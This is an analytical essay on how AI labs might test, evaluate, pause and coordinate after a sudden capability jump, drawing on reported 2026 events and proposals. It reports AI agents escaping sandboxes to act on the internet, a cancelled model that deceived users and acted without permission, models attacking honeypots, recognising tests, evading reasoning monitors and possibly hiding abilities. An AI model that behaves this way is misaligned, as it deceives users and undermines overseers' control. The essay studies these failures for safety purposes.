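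Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality used to halve every 12 months. At Davidson's threshold it would halve every 4 months, so after a year the lab would need an eighth as much instead of half. Davidson thinks reaching this threshold would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of research and development tasks.

A lab should notice the danger before it reaches that point. Davidson's warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, twice the old pace, at least plausibly because of AI. He chose such a long period so that a brief lucky streak would be less likely to set off the alarm. If AI is very likely to be the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough. He wants labs to measure their pace every two months.

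Anthropic may be close to this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the company apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. That is also a doubling, but over 12 months instead of 18, and compared with a later and possibly faster period than 2020–23. Benchmark scores also rise with more computing power, which Davidson's measure leaves out. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

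The warning sign is of little use in the first week after a capability jump, because an average over 18 months will barely have moved. Davidson therefore proposes a separate, deliberately easy test. A lab might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own could not triple the pace of progress. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not measure its size. If the model passes, the lab should pause unless it has strong protective measures. It can then give a few employees access and run a randomised trial of how much faster they work.

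Such tests quickly become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had saturated the company's best task-based tests of AI research by August 2026. A lab in that position knows that its model can pass the tests, but not how far the model's abilities exceed them.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a recent benchmark that is still far from saturated. It tests how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, which is one part of research taste. Its eight new research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carries them out, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming.

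Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and kept only the best attempt per task for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks.

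Efficiency of this kind has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models now reach a good answer much faster, but their best answers have improved far more slowly relative to the experts'. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component missing from the published literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this is only weak evidence that experts are still ahead.

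The 2.3 is not comparable to Davidson's threshold of three, which refers to the speed of a whole lab's software progress. TasteVal measures small experiments on one chip with a clear score to aim at, and it doesn't test choosing which problem to work on. Real research usually lacks such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

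The hypothetical lab could run a test like this in its first week. Eight tasks with six attempts each make 48 runs, which would all finish within five days on 48 chips. At Opus 5.5's average cost of $282 a run, the total would be about $13,500. The lab would have to exempt these runs from its four-hour limit on agents. It would also need to have tasks and human results ready in advance, because each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and each expert attempt cost over $9,000.

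Anthropic built a quicker test of judgement in safety research, which the lab could run on the first day. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the preferred answers only about 77% of the time, though, and a proposal that experts like may still fail when someone tries it.

### The Astra cyber finding

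When OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, it had only a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments as evidence. It tightened its safeguards without waiting for proof and continued testing.

Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws were public and some may have been in Astra's training data, which made the score less informative. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 severe, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

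Security experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

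The early decision turned out to be right, but it would have been reasonable even if Astra had fallen short. A false alarm would have delayed OpenAI's work by several weeks. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, a model that could break out of a browser's sandbox would have spent those weeks in test environments that OpenAI already knew were too weak. The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical lab, which should decide before testing starts what result would count as "cannot rule out".

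### When a weak test hides ability

As with ARC-AGI-3, a low score may only mean that the evaluators tested the model badly. In TasteVal, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of their setup in which Claude Opus 5.0 could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict its results, list reasons for abandoning an experiment and search the literature more widely.

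A better setup raised the older model's estimated efficiency by 38% and cost 53% more. The interval around that estimate includes no gain, but the older model was no longer clearly worse than its successor, Opus 5.5. A lab may therefore be able to get roughly the next model's performance from weights it already has by improving the setup. An evaluator who doesn't look for that setup will underestimate what a determined user, or someone who stole the weights, could do with them.

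Refusals can hide ability too. Opus 5.5 declined to do one of the eight TasteVal tasks, so its result is based on the other seven. Counting the refusal as a failure would have treated unwillingness as inability. For this reason, developers often remove refusals and safeguards before testing dangerous abilities, which makes the test more informative but also more dangerous if the test environment fails to contain the model.

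A near-general prototype is especially likely to get a weak test in its first week, because the tools and prompts were all built for its predecessor. The lab could give five of its 25 evaluators the sole job of raising the prototype's scores. Suppose the prototype completes four of Davidson's ten research tasks with the old tools, one short of the threshold of five. The lab would be foolish to treat that as a pass for safety, because a week's work on the tools might raise the score to seven. Some extra training on similar tasks can also bring out abilities that prompts miss, including some that a model is deliberately holding back, but nobody can be sure that it brings out all of them.

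### What a clean result proves

Evaluators testing for deception and unauthorised action usually hope to find none. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. The difference is large and encouraging, but how much a result of zero proves depends on the number of tests.

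If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because a model with a higher rate would have more than a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the hypothetical lab gave the prototype back to all 2,000 staff and each set it five tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures in 10,000 tasks every day. To get the bound down to 1 in 100,000, or one failure every ten days, the lab needs 300,000 clean trials. If each trial takes an hour and the lab runs 200 copies at once, 300 trials take an hour and a half, while 300,000 take 1,500 hours, or about nine weeks, which is half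 of the lab's lead over its nearest rival.

The trials also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one scenario are closer to one trial than to 300. Serious failures can be rare or occur only in unusual conditions that nobody thought to test. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

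Even 300,000 independent trials are not enough if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, because the bound then applies only to its behaviour in tests. Suppose the prototype behaves well in every trial but recognises 99% of them as tests. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every trial, the lab has no bound on its behaviour outside tests.

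This problem is getting worse. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

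A lab can't assume that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested than when it doesn't. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that everything was simulated, which may have led it to treat real companies' systems as part of an exercise.

Evaluators can partly address this problem by building tests from records of real work, which are harder to recognise, and by checking the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored ordinary use, and a difference would be a serious warning. The 60 people who still have access will produce thousands of ordinary requests for this comparison in the first weeks. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, which thezvi summarises, include tracking whether models notice or exploit evaluations and running stress tests under worst-case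 conditions.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Imperfect tests can still catch common faults. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems researchers found in internal testing. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

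Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Good results are evidence about the model tested, so a developer has to repeat the tests after every substantial round of training. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on it, so it evidently did not think the pretraining was at fault.

It is hard to know how much OpenAI gave up for safety in the GPT-6.1 decision. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about whether it has finished a job is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. We can't infer from this decision what OpenAI would do in the harder case of a model that customers would love but that showed faint signs of deception.

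### What outside evaluators add

For both decisions, OpenAI tested its own model and judged the results itself. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad news, and they may think of tests that the developer's staff have not. Working with them can also improve a developer's own search for incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the last of its four incidents, which dated from January. The company found it while putting together transcripts to share with METR in August.

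METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much an outsider can do with limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of that report. The reviewers ran no tests of their own and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

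Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

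This is only mildly reassuring about Anthropic's July models, and hardly reassuring at all about a near-general prototype. If a developer thinks a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, that reason disappears after a capability jump. The developer would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment evidence, in which METR had less confidence.

METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Commenting on METR's related study of the company's pace, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that reviewers form a clearer picture with more access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic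 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish also admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot of that study, which makes it harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious because a public account of how a lab sped up its research could make the race worse. A developer can partly make up for the lack of public checking by letting a second group of outsiders read the full version in confidence.

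Both reviews came out more than three months after the July date they covered. A review that slow would arrive after most of the hypothetical lab's four-month lead had gone. Much of the delay in outside evaluations comes before any testing begins, while lawyers agree terms, engineers set up accounts and the evaluators learn the company's systems. If that takes three weeks, it uses up nearly a fifth of that lead.

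Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company all the time, avoid most of this wait. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Embedded evaluators would already have accounts and would know which records to ask for when a new model did unexpectedly well. They could watch the first tests as they ran and ask for others the same day, and the lab could share their findings with officials before it finished its own report.

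Six researchers may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some things to go unreviewed. In an emergency, they should skip most of the paperwork and concentrate on the few matters where the developer has the strongest reason to fool itself. They could rerun the tests on which the model narrowly stayed below a threshold, try to raise its scores with better tools, and read raw transcripts that they, rather than the company's staff, had picked at random.

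## Halting further training and scaling

After a week of tests, the hypothetical lab knows that its prototype is a real advance in capability, but it doesn't know how the prototype behaves in long tasks. The larger successor is due to start training. The lab could stop everything, but "training" covers several kinds of work, and halting one may not stop the others.

### What a halt can stop

If the jump shows up before a training run has finished, the lab can stop the run. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so they can resume later and lose little except time. Stopping the run keeps the model from getting stronger, but staff can still use the latest checkpoint and build better tools around it.

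The lab could also stop RL on the finished prototype. In RL, unlike in pretraining, a model runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage during training. Halting RL removes that danger and keeps the prototype from learning new skills. But developers also use RL to teach good behaviour, so a complete halt would leave the prototype's current faults uncorrected.

Not training a successor avoids creating a stronger model with unknown flaws and a second set of weights that could be stolen, but it does not address the risks from the prototype itself. A halt also causes no delay until the date the training run would have started. If a run was due to start in four weeks, a lab could announce a six-week halt that delays its work by only two weeks.

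A lab that halts training can easily forget to limit the number of copies of the prototype it runs. Suppose it has reserved 50,000 chips for the successor, and serving the prototype to all its staff takes another 10,000. The idle chips could then run five times as many copies as the staff use. If those copies did AI research, the halt could speed up the work it was meant to slow. The lab should decide beforehand how else to use the chips, such as for running evaluations and monitors.

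Finally, researchers run small experiments to test new training methods on models far smaller than the prototype. A good method makes the next large run more efficient, so progress continues even while every large run is on hold. Stopping these experiments would make a halt much more complete, but alignment researchers need small training runs too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped its small experiments in 2026.

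### The pauses of 2026

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after agents it was training or testing got out of their closed environments and acted on the internet without permission.

In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced the pause on August 18, eleven days after its warning about Astra's cyber ability. This was the first time the company had paused any development on safety grounds, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Other research and product work continued. OpenAI used the time to attack its own research environments in search of weaknesses and to extend monitoring to more of its training.

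OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks and set no date for it. It first wanted to use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until the requirements were met, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held back some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the two weeks.

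Anthropic did not make such a pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI's second pause was shorter and broader. It covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, and lasted 11 days from September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said it would restart after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and testing the system further with simulated attacks (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Teams of its own AI agents then tried to break out and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1.

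Anthropic delayed a different stage, pretraining, and no incident prompted it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security falls short, according to CNA. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 others are following. Small-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, but by no means all.

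Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the actual one. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, filed on October 26, the company said it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. However, the prospectus doesn't show how much the delay cost, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two weeks after filing it.

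Rivals continued their own work during all of these halts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month Anthropic's pretraining would have begun. Both companies had presumably been preparing these releases since long before the halts. Each company therefore accepted the drawbacks of its own halt without benefiting much from the other's.

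### What six weeks cost

The hypothetical lab leads its nearest US rival by 4 months (17.3 weeks) and the best Chinese developer by 9 months (39 weeks). If it makes no progress for six weeks while the others continue, it loses about 35% of its lead over the US rival and about 15% of its lead over the Chinese developer.

That is the cost of a complete halt. If small experiments later recover two of the six weeks, the losses fall to 23% and 10%. The behaviour of rivals matters more:

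| During the six weeks | Lead left over nearest US rival | Lead left over best Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| The lab halts and the others carry on | 11.3 weeks | 33 weeks |
| The same, but small experiments recover two weeks | 13.3 weeks | 35 weeks |
| The nearest US rival halts too | 17.3 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Both rivals learn of the jump and work 1.5 times as fast | 5.6 weeks | 20 weeks |

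In the last case, the US rival needs only 11.6 weeks for work that would have taken it 17.3, and the halt uses up six of those 11.6 weeks. News of the jump shortens the lab's lead by almost as much as the halt does. The figure of 1.5 is invented, but rivals could plausibly speed up by moving chips and staff to whatever they think the lab has found.

This makes a halt awkward to explain. A lab that announces "we have stopped because our new model is far better than we expected" tells its rivals that there is a breakthrough to find. It could say only that it is improving its security, which would probably be true, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the halt was long enough. An unexplained halt may also start rumours that are as informative as an announcement.

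A more careful estimate would also include the time needed to restart. Engineers who have moved to other work need time to come back, and other teams may have claimed the chips. But labs rarely run exactly on schedule, and a halt that overlaps with a late delivery of new chips may add very little delay.

### Whether more scaling adds danger

The case for a halt has three premises: further scaling would add danger, the developer will use the time well, and a less careful rival will not take the lead in the meantime. A halt can be a mistake if any of them is false.

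There is fairly good evidence that further training can give a model abilities its developer didn't predict. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that major new abilities appeared as the company's models got better at predicting text, and that nobody knew beforehand which would appear when. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more of them soon, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models become more aware of being tested.

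A lab that doesn't understand its current model would probably understand the next one even less. A larger model would also weaken METR's reassurance about Anthropic, which rested mainly on the July models' limited abilities.

The best objection to halting is that training also makes models safer. In August, OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL, for example by rewarding models for honesty about what they had done. A lab that stops all RL gives up its main tool for correcting the prototype's behaviour. Some faults may also appear only in stronger models, so researchers cannot study them without building such models.

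This is a good reason to exempt some training from the halt, but a weak reason to start training the successor. The lab can test whether a correction works by running short RL experiments on the prototype or a smaller model, which is roughly what OpenAI did while its largest run was on hold. Further training can also make behaviour worse, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Some faults appear only in stronger models, but the lab can look for those in the prototype, which is much stronger than its earlier models and which it has barely begun to study.

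### Whether the developer will use the time well

A halt alone does not make a model safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the 2026 slowdowns a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that companies also needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders.

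OpenAI's record supports some of his doubts. After the first pause, it announced stronger isolation and monitoring, but another agent got out about a month later. The September pause went better, at least in finding problems, because the simulated attacks exposed real flaws that OpenAI could fix in days. But nobody outside OpenAI confirmed all of the repairs. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

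Six weeks is long enough for useful engineering. If 100 engineers move from capabilities to safety for that long, they provide more than 11 person-years of work, though newcomers are slow at first. They can close network connections, improve logs and build tests. They are much less likely to find out why a model deceives people, or how to tell whether it would behave differently outside a test. Researchers have worked on these questions for years without a reliable answer.

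A short halt suits problems that the lab already knows how to solve but has not yet fixed. If the main problem is that nobody can tell what the prototype is trying to do, a six-week halt will probably not resolve it. Before halting, the lab should list the work it plans to do, and after two weeks it should check how much of that work is getting done. If most staff are just waiting, the halt is using up the lab's lead over competitors for nothing.

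### Whether a less careful rival takes the lead

Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone achieves little. In an essay quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a chance to deliberate. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the others would never agree.

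The argument is strong against a long halt by one company but much weaker against a short one. The hypothetical lab has a four-month lead, so after a six-week halt it would still be more than 11 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, unless that rival had learned of the jump. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile as long as the competitor had less than a one-in-three chance of reaching general AI in the meantime. With that lead, a six-week halt probably meets this condition and a six-month halt probably doesn't.

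That example assumes that the rival is less careful. If the lab overrates its caution and both labs are equally risky, safety doesn't suffer if the rival gets ahead, and any reduction in the lab's own risk is a gain. A lab that admits it may be overrating its caution should therefore be more willing to halt.

Amodei has delayed training at his own company, Anthropic, but thinks that a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, which thezvi discusses: authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first, a pause would forgo AI's great potential benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely.

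thezvi thinks that the US lead over China is large enough, and that the United States has enough other ways to restrain China, to make the first reason less serious than it sounds. On the last, he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how the company would notice in time if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. That question separates the practical objection from the objection in principle. If Amodei's main worry is China, a pause that China joined would remove it. If he would still object, the expected benefits and his confidence in Anthropic's methods must be doing most of the work.

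Some people inside the companies want much more than a six-week delay. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depends on coordinating to slow it down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees who told Mills that their companies should stop training new models went further. Their case is that if nobody can tell whether the strongest existing models are safe, a fixed delay will end before anyone can, and each new model makes the problem harder.

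It is hard to get from one company halting to all of them halting. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. The halts of 2026 show that companies will stop for a while when they think their own systems require it, but not that any company would stop indefinitely.

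### Coordinated pausing

If several companies halt together, none of them loses ground to the others. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out how this could work in 2023:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
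3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place. The others do likewise where they need to.
5. They all resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The second step covers more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. It would halt training runs in progress, postpone scheduled ones and restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale. Alaga and Schuett would also stop fine-tuning, a form of further training, but their fourth step includes fine-tuning as one way to make the model safer. The scheme would therefore need an exemption for corrective training, which would have the same borderline cases as the exemption for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day rule.

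They leave open what counts as a "similar" model and how dangerous a result would have to be. The threshold should be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model fails to trigger it. For the hypothetical lab, the third step could be the most hazardous, because it would reveal the jump to rivals. If they broke the agreement and sped up, the lab would be in the worst row of the table above.

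Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, each company decides for itself under public pressure. In the second, companies sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells everyone when to stop and restart. In the fourth, the law requires all of this, with a regulator in charge. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good and what companies might accept. They warn that if there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

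The main legal obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts normally weigh an agreement's good effects against the bad, but they treat a few kinds as illegal regardless of their purpose. These include agreements to limit output, and a pact to stop developing and releasing products closely resembles one.

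Felstead finds that the legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because there is no agreement. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

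A company could argue that its agreement makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. A court might be more sympathetic if the risk were catastrophic. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general, who need not follow the federal government's view. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies would not be conspiring if they stopped to obey a law. In June 2026 he saw no sign that such a law was coming.

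The hypothetical lab could therefore halt alone on its first day, but its chief executive should not call a rival to agree on a restart date without first involving lawyers, and probably the government.

### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring these limits partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

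To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text that was not in its training data. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came, then for a text of *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text. With natural logarithms, that means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to about 40%. OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where this mean passes 50%.

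Under his proposal, an industry standard would set a first limit and state what developers must achieve before exceeding it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

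A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over Alaga and Schuett's Coordinated Pausing scheme, because developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and could stop a run as it approached the limit. Under Coordinated Pausing, the halt comes after a model has failed a test, when its weights already exist.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit, and Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists several himself. It leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit on perplexity alone would have stopped hardly any of that progress, and it would not cover the RL that OpenAI paused in the summer. Pachocki therefore wants other measurements as well.

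Companies also test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. This looks solvable, since Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model using OpenAI's test text and the same way of dividing it. A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, a small improvement in the score may bring a large gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits could allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

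Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman didn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick but wants enforcement through law. Without a verifier or a penalty, common limits would be close to Alaga and Schuett's weakest version. If companies added both by contract, they would probably run into the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

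Such a limit would help the hypothetical lab only if it already existed, because the prototype might exceed it before anyone had agreed on the number. The lab could still set and publish its own limit for the successor without anyone else's consent.

### What companies have promised

Of the three leading companies' policies, only OpenAI's framework is known to have triggered a halt, and that halt was partial. In August the company slowed work on Astra to meet the framework's requirement for safeguards during development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

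A clause in the same framework, dating from April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival. Critics saw the clause as a sign of competitive pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's promise changed more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to delay development if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The policy now relies more on published risk reports. A company that has just found a capability jump is more likely than usual to be in the lead, so the condition might well be met when it matters most. But Anthropic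 itself judges both whether it leads and how large the risk is, and it could easily doubt a four-month lead that it can only guess at.

Google DeepMind never made as clear a promise to stop. Alaga and Schuett noted in 2023 that its published plans for testing dangerous capabilities contained no explicit commitment to pause. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal use. Both reviews come before the use of a finished model and do not by themselves stop its training.

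None of these policies would determine whether the hypothetical lab should halt, because each leaves the decisive judgement to the company that stands to lose from halting. A written commitment still helps, because employees and journalists can ask why the company hasn't kept it. OpenAI's commitment may also have been easier to follow in August because the company didn't first have to argue about whether Critical ability required any response.

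### What evidence should allow a restart

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the conditions for restarting training should be stricter than those for stopping it. A model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set. The lab should write these conditions down on the first day, before it knows which ones will be inconvenient to meet.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current approach, which includes safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because alignment is least certain during training, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring then, and trains frontier models without live internet access. In its September guidelines for RL, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, according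 to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

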